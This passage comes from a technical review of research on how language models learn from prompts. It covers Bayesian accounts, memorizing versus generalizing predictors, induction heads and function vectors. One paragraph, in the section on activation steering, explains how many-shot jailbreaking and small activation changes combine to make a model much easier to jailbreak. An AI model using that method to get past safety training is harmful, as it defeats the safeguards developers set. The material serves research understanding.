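With three symbols and 300 tokens, the penalty is about 25 bits for an order-1 model and 222 bits for an order-3 model. If both fit the prompt equally well, the order-1 model is strongly favored. But if the prompt comes from an order-3 chain, the order-3 model's advantage in fit grows in proportion to the prompt's length and eventually outweighs its extra penalty.

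But a transformer trained only on order-3 chains went on using order-3 statistics when the prompt came from an order-1 chain. Its training rewarded this, since an ideal predictor for that training data has no simpler hypothesis to choose. So next-token prediction favors explanations that would have given short codes on the training data, rather than simple explanations in general. It favors simple ones when the training data contain enough simple tasks.

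Deora and colleagues gave GPT-4 examples that fitted two rules, "copy the first bit" and "take the majority of three other bits", and its answers to new questions followed the copying rule. When the examples fitted only the majority rule, its answers agreed more with that rule. The test was small, with 50 prompts for each setting.

### Prompts unlike the training data

Riechers and colleagues limit their claim to prompts from the training distribution. The loss doesn't measure how a network responds to a context that could never occur in training, so two networks with the same perfect loss could respond to such a context in completely different ways. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) has a similar restriction, since its theory covers test tasks drawn from the same mixture as the training tasks.

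The two coins show how adaptation can go wrong outside that distribution. Suppose the observer who expects a 90% coin or a 10% coin gets a fair one. The first toss takes 1 bit to encode, and the second takes 1.38 bits on average. As the tosses continue, the average approaches 1.74 bits per toss, because the observer is nearly always confident in one of the two wrong coins. The observer updates correctly after each toss, but is choosing between two options that are both false.

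Longer training can make a model worse at learning from unfamiliar prompts. Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, studied documents whose words come from one of a fixed number of topics, each with its own word frequencies. A predictor reaches the lowest possible training loss by storing those frequencies and identifying each document's topic. A cruder predictor, which counts the words so far, works as well on new topics as on familiar ones. With enough topics, small transformers trained on a modest number of documents had not yet reached the minimum loss. They behaved like the cruder predictor and so handled new topics well. As the number of training tokens grew past the number of parameters that define the topics (about 16,000 for 512 topics and 32 words), the loss fell further on familiar topics but rose on new ones.

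The Occam argument has a similar gap. Elmoznino and colleagues say that nothing guarantees a short code on a new kind of task. They gave GPT-4 the rules of Mastermind and some scored guesses, then asked it to predict the next score. It did far worse than the small network trained on Mastermind, and worse than a baseline that ignored the guess and predicted each score according to how often it had appeared in the prompt. GPT-4 is now an old model, and the prompt required an immediate answer, so the result is weak evidence about what current models can do. But it does show that very broad pretraining had not made GPT-4 a general-purpose learner.

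Other models have done better on unfamiliar tasks than the theory would lead us to expect. Breslow, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners*, tested Evo2, a model trained mainly to predict the next letter of DNA. They wrote 100 rules for transforming strings of eight bits, such as reversing them or flipping every bit, and spelled the bits as DNA letters. With one example, Evo2 did much worse than always guessing the most common output. With more examples, its accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of their number, as it did for Qwen3 language models on the same rules written in digits. Evo2 was best at copying and at local changes. Genomes are full of repeated and slightly altered sequences, so Evo2 may have been reusing a skill that its training rewarded.

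Breslow and colleagues also doubt that networks trained on families of artificial tasks are a good guide to large pretrained models. They cite a network trained on linear functions and cosines that failed on combinations of the two, whereas language models handle a much wider range of problems. If they are right, the experiments of Elmoznino and colleagues show what the objective can produce, but some of language models' flexibility may come from something else.

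It is also hard to say which prompts count as unfamiliar. Almost every long prompt is a new string of words, but lists of French words with translations are a common kind of text, while invented codes applied to invented words are much rarer. Elmoznino and colleagues suggest that a network could handle a new task if the task combined familiar parts and the network was biased towards recombining them. Their theory allows for this but doesn't predict it, because the training loss doesn't determine whether a network has that bias.

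## Inferring a known task or learning a new one

A model could use examples of a task in its prompt in two ways. In task recognition, it identifies which known task the examples come from. In task learning, it works out a new mapping from inputs to outputs. The observer with two biased coins could only do task recognition, so when the coin was fair, it had to choose between two wrong answers.

Much of the research on this difference treats in-context learning as Bayesian inference. The model starts with a prior, which is a set of possible tasks and a probability for each, and updates those probabilities as it reads the examples.

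### A prompt as evidence about a task

An early version of this account came from Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. In their theory, every training document has a hidden concept, such as the usual pattern of a short biography, and a model has to infer that concept to predict the later sentences. Suppose a prompt says that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, and ends with "Marie Curie was". The same inference then identifies the pattern of name followed by nationality, and "Polish" becomes likely. In symbols,

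P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(answer | prompt, concept) × P(concept | prompt),

where the sum runs over all the concepts in the training data.

Prompts of this kind don't read like ordinary documents, since a real biography rarely jumps from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues proved that the inference still succeeds if each example gives more evidence for the right concept than the unnatural transitions between examples give against it. For example, if each example favors the right concept over a rival by 4 bits and each transition counts against it by 1 bit, five examples give a net 15 bits, or odds of about 33,000 to 1. Longer examples help because they provide more evidence per transition.

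The researchers tested the theory on artificial documents generated from five concepts. Small transformers and recurrent networks predicted better as the number and length of examples in the prompt increased. When a transformer was trained on only one concept, extra examples made no difference, because there was nothing to infer. A transformer trained on all five could not learn from prompts based on new concepts. This is consistent with the theory, which assumes that the prompt's concept is among those in the training data.

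Training loss predicted in-context accuracy poorly in these experiments. In one setting, a 12-layer transformer had a loss of 1.33 on new documents and answered 81% of prompts correctly, while a recurrent network had a loss of 1.35 and answered 96% correctly. This could happen because the prompts were unlike the training documents.

### Two predictors for the same prompt

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, describe recognition and learning as two predictors with different priors. The memorizing predictor's prior covers only the tasks seen in training, while the generalizing predictor's prior is the wider distribution those tasks were drawn from.

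Suppose a model trains on sequences of balls drawn from two urns, one with 20% red balls and one with 80%, and each ball goes back before the next draw. A prompt then shows six red balls and four blue ones. The memorizing predictor works like this:

1. A red ball is four times as likely to come from the 80% urn, and a blue ball is four times as likely to come from the 20% urn. Four of the reds cancel the four blues, and the other two favor the 80% urn by 4 × 4 = 16 to 1.
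2. If the urns were equally common in training, the probability of the 80% urn is now 16/17, or 0.94.
3. The probability that the next ball is red is 0.94 × 0.8 + 0.06 × 0.2 = 0.76.

The generalizing predictor allows for any urn. If it starts with every proportion q of red balls equally likely, after the ten draws the probability of each q is proportional to q⁶(1 − q)⁴. The average of q is then (6 + 1)/(10 + 2) ≈ 0.58. In general, the predictor adds one to the count of each color and divides by the new total.

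| Balls in the prompt | Memorizing predictor | Generalizing predictor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 6 red, 4 blue | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| 8 red, 2 blue | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| 60 red, 40 blue | 0.80 | 0.60 |

If the balls come from the 80% urn, the memorizing predictor reaches the right answer sooner. If they come from a new urn with 60% red balls, it settles on 0.80 and never corrects this, so it uses about 0.15 extra bits per ball.

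Both predictors apply the same rule of inference, so on this account learning a new task is still a kind of recognition, but from a much larger set of candidates. Their predictions can also match. With nine training urns containing 10%, 20%, and so on up to 90% red balls, the memorizing predictor would also give 0.58 for the prompt with six red balls and four blue.

### How many tasks a model needs to see

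The predictor a network learns depends on how many different tasks it trains on. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on linear regression. Each task was a list of eight random numbers, w. Each example paired an input x, also eight numbers, with an output y = w · x plus noise. Each training sequence contained 16 examples of one task. The researchers varied the number of tasks but always generated new examples.

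The memorizing predictor for this problem is a weighted average of the training tasks. The weight of task i is proportional to exp(−Eᵢ/2σ²), where Eᵢ is the task's total squared error on the examples so far and σ² is the variance of the noise. The generalizing predictor is ridge regression, a standard statistical method:

ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy,

where X contains the inputs, y the outputs, and I is the identity matrix. It doesn't refer to the training tasks at all.

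With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the memorizing predictor and did badly on new tasks. With more tasks, it moved towards ridge regression. The effect of longer training changed at a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Below it, training on more sequences from the same tasks eventually moved the model towards memorizing. Above it, more training brought the model closer to ridge regression, even though memorizing would have given a lower training loss.

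The training tasks covered too little of the space to explain this result. Nine values for each of eight numbers make 43 million combinations, and at the threshold the memorizing predictor was still much worse than ridge regression on new tasks. The transformer also beat a version of the memorizing predictor that replaced each stored task with a small range of similar ones, so imprecise memory alone doesn't explain its success on new tasks.

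A shortage of storage may not explain it either. A transformer of this design has about 1.6 million weights, which could hold 5.7 million bits at 3.6 bits per weight. The 32,768 tasks consist of 262,144 numbers, so there would be room for more than 20 bits per number. The model may have more difficulty comparing a prompt with thousands of stored tasks in one pass than storing them. Capacity does matter in smaller networks, where adding layers or width raised the threshold. Stronger weight decay lowered the threshold but also made the models' predictions worse.

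### Loss against complexity

Wurgaft and colleagues set out to explain why a network would learn the generalizing predictor at all, given that memorizing almost always has a lower training loss. They trained small transformers on urns, linear regression and a classification task. After a short initial period, the networks' behavior in all three lay close to one of the two predictors or somewhere between them. The researchers therefore modeled a network's prediction as

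p_M × (memorizing prediction) + (1 − p_M) × (generalizing prediction).

With p_M = 0.3, the prediction for six red balls and four blue would be 0.3 × 0.76 + 0.7 × 0.58 = 0.64.

They treat p_M as a second layer of Bayesian inference, in which training gradually gathers evidence about which predictor to use. After N training steps on D tasks, the natural logarithm of the odds p_M/(1 − p_M) is

γN^(1−α) (L_G − L_M) − ln 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β).

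L_G and L_M are the average losses of the generalizing and memorizing predictors on the training tasks, and K_G and K_M are their complexities in bits. The first term grows with training and usually favors memorizing. The second doesn't depend on the amount of training, and it favors generalizing whenever the memorizing predictor is more complex.

The formula assumes that a network's loss falls as a power of the amount of training. Later steps therefore add less evidence than earlier ones, which is why N has the exponent 1 − α. The formula also assumes that training is biased towards simple solutions, which gives a predictor with complexity K a prior probability proportional to 2^(−K^β).

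To approximate Kolmogorov complexity, the researchers wrote each predictor as a short program, attached any data it needed, and ran four standard compressors on the result. They used the size of the smallest compressed file as K. The memorizing predictor has to include its table of tasks, so its complexity grows with D.

The model's only free parameters are α, β and γ. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted them on 80% of the combinations of N and D and tested the model on the rest. They repeated this for 72 sets of conditions, each with 11 training runs. Compared with the transformers' predictions, the model's predictions had an average R² of 0.97 in linear regression, an agreement of 0.92 in classification, and a rank correlation of 0.97 for the urns.

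The fit is impressive for a model with only three parameters, though the researchers fitted them separately for each set of conditions. In three of the classification conditions, they also had to multiply the measured size of the generalizing program by five, because their measure didn't account for how much easier it was for a transformer to memorize a few items. They tested the model only on sequences from the training tasks, so whether it can predict a network's answers on new tasks is still unknown.

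This result is relevant to a gap in the argument of Elmoznino and colleagues, which is that the training loss does not penalize a learner for being complex. Wurgaft and colleagues assume a penalty on complexity and find that their transformers behaved as if there were one, but they don't show where it comes from.

### How generalization appears and fades

The formula implies that a network can learn to handle new tasks and later lose the ability. Suppose the first term is 0.01√N and the complexity gap is worth 10. These are made-up values, but they show the pattern:

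| Training steps | Log-odds of memorizing | Weight on memorizing |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | −9 | 0.0001 |
| 640,000 | −2 | 0.12 |
| 1,000,000 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1,440,000 | 2 | 0.88 |
| 4,000,000 | 10 | 0.99995 |

Early in training, the network generalizes because the simpler predictor has the higher prior. The memorizing predictor's lower loss slowly outweighs that advantage, and the network gets worse at new tasks. The transformers showed this pattern when trained on an intermediate number of tasks.

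In grokking, the change goes the other way, from memorizing to generalizing. In the division task that Song and Ye studied, the general procedure gets every training example right, so a network can switch to it without losing training accuracy. But with a limited set of urns, the general method always has a higher training loss than memorizing.

Adding tasks delays the switch because the memorizing predictor needs a bigger table and because its advantage in loss shrinks as the training tasks cover more of the possibilities. In the made-up example, doubling the complexity gap moves the halfway point from 1 million steps to 4 million, and so does halving the difference in loss. If the two predictors become almost indistinguishable on the training data, the switch may never happen. Wurgaft and colleagues found that the time to the switch grew faster than the number of tasks. In their longest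 runs, of up to 10 million steps, the switch happened even later than the formula predicted.

Wurgaft and colleagues also dispute the claim that, above Raventós and colleagues' threshold, more training only improves generalization. In their own regression runs, networks that still generalized after 100,000 steps were moving closer to both predictors, but faster towards the memorizing one. The two findings are compatible because Raventós and colleagues measured the distance to ridge regression, which can shrink while a network approaches the memorizing predictor even faster. The runs Wurgaft and colleagues highlight also had 256 or 512 tasks, while the threshold for Raventós and colleagues' small model was between 2,048 and 4,096. The thresholds may differ because the two experiments used different amounts of noise, but a run well above the threshold would be a better test. When Raventós and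 colleagues trained their small model four times as long, the threshold stayed the same.

Wider networks memorized more. The formula represents this with a smaller β, which reduces the effect of a given difference in complexity. With complexities of 10,000 and 5,000 bits, for example, K_M^β − K_G^β is about 29 when β is 0.5 and about 3 when β is 0.3. But the researchers estimated β from the networks' behavior, so the formula describes the effect of width without explaining it. The effect is consistent with the idea behind compression pressure, that a tighter limit on what a network can implement pushes it towards a general method. It also suggests that a larger language model needs more varied training data to keep generalizing, although nobody has tested this at full scale.

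Many networks trained at a constant learning rate also departed from the ideal Bayesian learner by stopping partway towards memorizing. Lowering the rate during training could bring them closer to the predicted path, though in one regression experiment this worked with a 500-step warm-up but not with a 5,000-step one.

### Shifting belief in a large model

The same arithmetic describes some behavior of full-sized language models. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) compares examples in a prompt with activation steering, which changes a model's behavior by adding a vector to its activations. The vector is usually the difference between the model's average activations on two contrasting sets of text, such as harmful and harmless requests.

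The main experiments used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and five personas that the model does not normally adopt, including psychopathy and narcissism. Each prompt contained up to 128 example answers that fitted a persona, followed by a question about whether the model would say a given statement. As the number of examples grew, the probability of a fitting answer rose slowly, then quickly, and then leveled off.

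In their account, examples supply evidence for the persona and steering changes its prior. The log-odds of the persona are then the sum of a starting value, an amount that depends on the strength of the steering, and evidence that grows as a power of the number of examples. Suppose the starting value is −6, a probability of 0.2%, and n examples add 0.75√n. Without steering, the model reaches even odds after 64 examples. Steering that adds 3 would raise the probability to only 5% on its own, but it would cut the number of examples needed to 16.

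This is relevant to many-shot jailbreaking, in which a user fills a long prompt with examples of behavior the developers trained the model to avoid. A small change to the activations could make a model much easier to jailbreak while hardly affecting its answers to short prompts.

The fitted model predicted the probabilities at steering strengths left out of the fit, with an average correlation of 0.98. This is good evidence that the two effects add up in log-odds, but weaker evidence that the language model holds anything like a prior, because any process that adds up influences and converts the total into a probability would give the same curves. The personas are also a case of task recognition, since the researchers deliberately chose behaviors that a capable model could already produce. A further experiment, which swapped the meanings of sentiment labels for financial news, comes closer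 to task learning.

### Learning functions from examples

Random functions make a better test of task learning, because a model is very unlikely to have seen the exact function before. *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* (Akata, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen-3 models with 8 to 32 billion weights. The researchers gave each model up to 49 noisy points from such a function and asked for the value at a new point. The functions came from Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over curves, so the researchers could calculate the best possible prediction from the same points.

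The models' errors generally came close to this ideal as the number of examples grew, even for functions of four variables. They were also well below the error from copying the value at the nearest known point. But copying is a weak baseline, because at the noise level that Akata and colleagues report, always guessing the functions' average value would do at least as well.

They also tried to work out what prior the models use. The models' predictions were most probable under a prior for jagged functions and least probable under one for smooth functions. But the ideal predictor for smooth functions gave the same result, because a jagged prior allows a wider range of values. Correcting for this removed some of the apparent preference for jagged functions. In the models' predictions, values at distant points still seemed to be only weakly related. Fine-tuning on smooth functions moved the predictions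 towards those of a smooth prior, so developers can change the prior through training.

A model can recognize and learn on the same prompt. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* considers tasks from several families, such as straight lines and more complicated curves. It divides a model's expected error into the gap between the model and the ideal Bayesian predictor, and the uncertainty that remains even for the ideal predictor. Uncertainty about the family shrinks exponentially with the number of examples, so after a few examples almost all the remaining uncertainty is about which member of the family is correct. The result for the gap applies to a simplified transformer that gives every example equal attention.

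### Whether in-context learning is Bayesian

Several experiments conflict with the Bayesian account. If the examples in a prompt are independent draws from one task, a Bayesian predictor that models them as independent will make the same prediction whatever their order. But order does affect the predictions of trained networks. Xie and colleagues put the same four examples in all 24 possible orders and found that accuracy varied by 10 to 40 percentage points.

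Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, used a different test, based on what they call the martingale property. A model should not change its predictions, on average, by reading data that it made up itself. The generalizing predictor passes. After six red balls and four blue, it gives red a probability of 7/12. If it draws an imaginary ball from this prediction and adds it to the prompt, the new probability is 8/13 when the ball is red and 7/13 when it is blue. The average is

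7/12 × 8/13 + 5/12 × 7/13 = 7/12,

so the imaginary ball has taught it nothing.

Falck and colleagues ran the test on models from GPT-3 to GPT-4, along with Llama 2 and Mistral. Given 50 simulated coin flips, most models passed when they generated 25 more, although GPT-4 often failed. Failures were more common when they generated 100. With numbers from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. In some models, uncertainty about the coin also shrank too slowly with extra data. Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian.

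Falck and colleagues point out that small lapses accumulate over a long sequence, which may explain some of the failures. If the chance of a lapse is 1% at each step, the chance of at least one is 22% over 25 steps and 63% over 100. They also suggest that training GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to follow instructions may explain why these models did worse on coin flips than the larger GPT-3. All of the models tested are now old.

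A deeper difficulty is that the test assumes a prior under which the data are exchangeable, meaning that every order is equally likely. Ordinary text is not exchangeable, and a prior suited to web pages would allow for trends, repetition and changes of subject. A predictor with such a prior could fail the test while following Bayes' rule exactly. The failures still matter in practice. Falck and colleagues give the example of a drug company that uses a model to simulate the remaining patients in a trial. The order of the patients is irrelevant there, and a model that learns from the patients it simulates would give misleading results.

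Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that language models aren't exact Bayesian predictors, and ask how much the deviations add to code length. Suppose the right probability of red is 0.58, and a model gives 0.50 with the examples in one order and 0.66 in another, so that the average is exactly right. The two answers differ by 16 percentage points, but using either one instead of 0.58 adds only about 0.02 bits per prediction. More generally, the expected code length from using one arbitrary order is the code length of the averaged prediction plus a penalty for order, which is never negative.

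They measured these costs in two Qwen2.5 models. After 256 random binary digits, the models' predictions were 0.020 and 0.011 bits worse than the Bayesian ones. Predicting from the observed frequencies would work equally well with that much data, so small samples are more informative. After four digits, the 7-billion-weight model's predictions, averaged over different orders of the digits, were closer to the Bayesian predictions than to the raw frequencies. One reason is that raw frequencies give zero probability to any digit that hasn't appeared yet, while the model's predictions allow for it.

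Order sensitivity seems to come from the signals that mark each token's position. Chlon and colleagues trained small transformers without these signals, and order had almost no effect on their predictions. In the 7-billion-weight model, restarting the position count at each example made predictions vary about 21 times less with order. But it also raised the loss slightly on the same task, and by much more on a task where the first example had a special role. The effect of order also varies between models. When the prompt contained evidence passages for a factual question, averaging over orders reduced the loss per token about ten times as much in Qwen2.5-7B as in Llama-3.1-8B.

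Some of the disagreement is also about the word "Bayesian". Raventós and colleagues called their transformers non-Bayesian above the threshold, because the best predictor for the training tasks is the memorizing one. Wurgaft and colleagues reply that ridge regression is also Bayesian, with a prior over all possible tasks, and that learning it can be the best choice for a learner that favors simple solutions. They argue that researchers should ask under which assumptions in-context learning is Bayesian.

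This is a fair reply, but it makes the claim easier to defend and less informative. Any model that gives a probability to every text can count as Bayesian with respect to some prior, so the claim can be tested only if researchers fix the prior in advance or restrict it enough to make predictions that could fail. Wurgaft and colleagues did this for small transformers, where they knew every training task. Raventós and colleagues note that it is unclear how to divide a language model's training text into tasks, let alone count them. Without a list of tasks, nobody can calculate the memorizing predictor's predictions and compare them with a large model's.

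## How a forward pass adapts to the prompt

The Bayesian account describes which predictions a model should make from a prompt, but not how the network computes them in a forward pass, the single run through the layers that turns a prompt into next-token probabilities.

Some explanations of that process describe steps the network carries out, while others describe a different computation that would have the same result. As with the three sales-tax networks, researchers can't tell which computation a network performs from matching answers alone, so they also have to examine its parts or interfere with them.

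### Induction heads

The best-understood mechanism is the induction head, an attention head that continues repeated sequences. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines it by its behavior on a repeated sequence of random tokens. At each token in the second copy, the head attends to the token that followed it in the first copy and makes the model more likely to predict that token.

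Suppose the text so far is "zib mol tak zib", where each invented word is one token. Two heads in different layers cooperate to predict "mol":

1. In an earlier layer, a head attends from each token to the one before it and copies information about that token into the residual stream. The vector for "mol" now also records that "zib" came before it.
2. In a later layer, the induction head forms a query from the current token, "zib". Its keys depend on what came before each token, so the query matches "mol" and not the first "zib".
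3. The head copies information about "mol" to the current position, which raises the probability of "mol" as the next token.

| Token | Preceding token, as recorded in the key | Matches the query "zib" |
|---|---|---|
| zib | None | No |
| mol | zib | Yes |
| tak | mol | No |
| zib | tak | No |

The procedure works for any tokens, including sequences that never occurred in training, so it is a general rule rather than a stored table. It also reduces the number of bits needed to encode repeated text. Fifty random tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 take about 780 bits to encode the first time. With a perfect induction head, a second copy would take almost no bits after its first token. Compressors such as gzip exploit the same kind of repetition.

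Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. They measured in-context learning as the loss on the 50th token minus the loss on the 500th. In models with more than one layer, this difference rose abruptly from less than 0.2 bits to about 0.6 bits, and induction heads formed at the same time. In a passage from *Harry Potter* that repeats the name "The Dursleys", the models became much better at predicting the end of the name, but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then.

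One-layer transformers don't form induction heads, because the mechanism needs one head to use the output of another in an earlier layer. When Olsson and colleagues let each key mix in information from the preceding token, one-layer models made the same improvement as deeper ones. Removing induction heads from small models without MLPs eliminated almost all of their in-context learning. For large models, the evidence was mainly correlational, and Olsson and colleagues called their case preliminary and indirect.

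Some induction heads do more than copy text literally. In a model with 13 billion weights, one head attended to the matching words when the model translated a sentence between English, French and German. Another handled lists such as "June grape: 1, blue pear: 3, July bird: 0", where the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a color and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. It put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the right category. Olsson and colleagues suggest that such heads match similar meanings the way simpler ones match identical tokens.

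Later research partly explains the abruptness. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) found that, in a modified transformer trained on a minimal task, the training time before an induction head appears grows with the square of the context length. Doubling the context length would therefore roughly quadruple that time.

### Function vectors

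Copying can't explain how a model answers "cold" after the examples "big: small, fast: slow, hot:", because "cold" does not appear in the prompt. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, found that a few attention heads carry a compact representation of the task. To extract it for a task such as giving antonyms, they:

1. Ran the model on many prompts with examples of antonyms and averaged each head's output at the last token.
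2. Shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the prompts no longer showed what the task was.
3. Ran the model on the shuffled prompts, replacing one head's output at a time with its average from step 1, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.
4. Selected the heads with the largest effects across many tasks and added up their average outputs for antonyms.

In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, the function vector for antonyms is the sum of outputs from 10 of the 448 attention heads.

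The researchers then gave the model a word with no examples and added the vector to the residual stream about a third of the way through the layers. The table shows average accuracy on six tasks, including antonyms, capital cities and translation into French. It covers only questions the model could answer correctly with ten proper examples.

| Model | No examples | No examples, vector added | Shuffled examples | Shuffled examples, vector added |
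|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| GPT-NeoX | 6.7% | 57.1% | 32.5% | 90.7% |
| Llama 2 70B | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

The vector also worked in ordinary sentences. When GPT-J completed sentences beginning 'The word "x", means', adding the antonym vector raised the share of completions containing the antonym from 1.5% to 55.2%.

The vector seems to trigger a procedure rather than carry it out. The same vector has to work for every word, so it can't contain the answers. It also has much less effect when added in late layers, presumably because too few layers remain to carry out the procedure. The vector does more than make likely answers more probable. Todd and colleagues built other vectors that favored the same 100 top output tokens as the antonym vector, and accuracy with them was 4.8%, compared with 48.2% for the antonym vector.

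Function vectors can sometimes be combined by adding and subtracting them. To get the capital of the last country in a list, Todd and colleagues took the vector for "copy the last item", added the one for "give the capital of the first item", and subtracted the one for "copy the first item". With the resulting vector, GPT-J named the correct capital 60% of the time, compared with 32% when it had ten examples. But when the same method was used to translate the last item into French, GPT-J was correct only 6% of the time, compared with 45% from examples.

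This is some of the most direct support for premise 4, because a compact representation of the task changes what the model does. But the experiments mostly involve task recognition. For example, GPT-J already knew many antonyms, and the vector made it use them. The experiments also don't show that the model would adapt less well if its other representations were less compact.

### Which heads matter

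In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared the two mechanisms in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. They scored every head both as an induction head and as a function vector head (one that contributes to function vectors). In seven of the models, no head was in the top 2% on both scores. But heads that scored high on one also tended to score fairly high on the other, so an experiment that removed only one kind could give misleading results.

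The researchers therefore removed the strongest induction heads while sparing the top function vector heads, and vice versa. To remove a head, they replaced its output with its average across tasks. They tested the models on 19 tasks, with ten examples in each prompt. In models with more than a billion weights, removing function vector heads reduced accuracy substantially, while removing induction heads reduced it about as little as removing random heads. In the smallest model, removing either kind had a similar effect.

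Yin and Steinhardt got different results when they used Olsson and colleagues' measure, the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens. Removing induction heads then had the larger effect in models with at least 345 million weights, although the gap shrank in bigger models. So part of the disagreement comes from using "in-context learning" to mean any fall in loss along a text, including those from repeated names and phrases.

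The comparison is probably biased somewhat toward function vector heads. The researchers chose them by their effect on answers to tasks like those in the test, but chose induction heads by where they attend in random text. Using separate tasks to choose and test the heads reduces this bias but doesn't eliminate it. Induction heads matter much more when the test is to predict patterns in artificial token sequences. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights performed at chance once these heads were removed. A model with 3 billion weights did much worse without them but stayed above chance.

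In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps and function vector heads after about 16,000. Many of the function vector heads began as induction heads, but Yin and Steinhardt found no change in the other direction. They suggest that learning to copy helps the model develop the more abstract mechanism. Removing function vector heads with low induction scores still harmed performance a lot. This is hard to reconcile with the alternative explanation that these heads do both jobs, and that their induction scores fall only because they take on more functions.

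### Separate heads for recognition and learning

Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, looked for separate attention heads for task recognition and task learning, but defined both terms more narrowly than usual. In their experiments, recognition means identifying the set of possible answers, such as "positive" and "negative", and learning means working out which answer goes with which text.

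Each answer has a direction in the residual stream that raises its probability. A head's recognition score is the length of the part of its output that lies in the space spanned by these directions. Its learning score measures how strongly that part favors the right answer over the wrong ones. Suppose the stream has three dimensions, of which the first raises "positive", the second raises "negative" and the third affects neither. If "positive" is correct, two heads might score as follows:

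| Output of the head | Recognition score | Learning score |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 3, 0) | 4.24 | 0 |
| (1, −1, 4) | 1.41 | 1.41 |

The first head makes both answers more likely but doesn't help the model choose between them. The second has less influence on the pair, but all of it favors the right answer.

The main experiments used Llama-3-8B and seven sets of classification questions, with eight examples per prompt. Removing the top 3% of recognition heads cut the share of responses that were one of the possible answers from nearly 100% to about 20%. Removing the top learning heads cut that share by only about 10% but lowered accuracy by about 30%, so the model still usually gave one of the possible answers, but more often the wrong one.

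Recognition heads attend to the answers in the examples more than other heads do, while learning heads attend mostly to the new question. The learning heads' focus on the question is surprising if they work out the mapping, because the mapping is in the examples. Yang and colleagues suggest that these heads pick up the meaning of the question and match it to an answer. Other heads may already have gathered the information from the examples, or the model may be using what it learned in training about, say, favorable reviews.

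The researchers also disrupted the prompts in two ways. When they scrambled the letters of the example texts, there was no mapping left to learn, and removing the learning heads made almost no difference. When they replaced the answers with arbitrary ones such as "0" and "1", removing the learning heads still reduced accuracy, which suggests that these heads use information from the prompt. But removing the recognition heads, which they had identified using the original answers, had little effect. Yang and colleagues take this as evidence that the two functions are independent. It also weakens the case that the recognition heads are a general mechanism for recognizing possible answers, because the model still had to recognize "0" and "1".

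Yang and colleagues found that induction heads overlapped much more with recognition heads than with learning heads, and that removing induction heads also made the model give responses outside the set of possible answers. This seems to conflict with Yin and Steinhardt's finding that induction heads matter little. But Yang and colleagues also removed induction heads that were recognition heads, and losing those could have caused much of the harm.

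The researchers also added the heads' outputs to prompts that had no examples. Outputs from recognition heads restored accuracy to about the level reached with examples, while those from learning heads helped less. When the task was to write a favorable or unfavorable film review, the learning heads' outputs helped more, because there was no short list of answers to recognize and the ability to produce the right kind of text mattered more.

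### Learning by gradient descent

One proposal is that a forward pass trains a small model on the examples in the prompt. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) showed that one simplified attention layer can do the equivalent of one step of gradient descent.

Suppose the examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4), and a learner has to fit y = wx, starting from w = 0. Its loss is half the average squared error. The gradient at the start is

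−(1 × 2 + 2 × 4) / 2 = −5.

A step of size 0.4 raises w to 2, so for a new input of 3 the learner predicts 6.

Now take an attention head that uses each example's x as its key and y as its value, and the new input as its query. Linear attention leaves out the step that turns scores into proportions. The scores are therefore 1 × 3 = 3 and 2 × 3 = 6, and the head adds up 3 × 2 + 6 × 4 = 30. Multiplying by 0.2, which is the step size divided by the number of examples, gives 6 again. In general, both methods predict

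(η/N) Σ yᵢ(xᵢ · x),

where η is the step size, N is the number of examples and x is the new input. The head never computes w. If the learner starts from other weights, the values have to be its current errors instead of the y's.

A transformer needs particular weights to implement an algorithm, and training won't necessarily find them, as *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) points out. Von Oswald and colleagues therefore trained a linear attention layer on random regression problems with ten examples each. The layer performed as well as one step of gradient descent, including on inputs of a different scale from those in training. After allowing for equivalent ways of writing the weights, they found that the trained weights matched the ones they had constructed. Networks with several layers did better than plain gradient descent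 by also correcting for the curvature of the loss.

Akyürek and colleagues had meanwhile devised a more complicated construction that used several full transformer layers, including MLPs. Their trained transformers matched the performance of models fitted by gradient descent, but von Oswald and colleagues point out that it was unclear whether training finds the constructed weights. Von Oswald and colleagues expected their own result to explain only a limited part of in-context learning.

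Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, argue that these results say little about language models. They have several objections:

- The small transformers trained only on sequences of examples from the kind of task in the test, while language models train on ordinary text.
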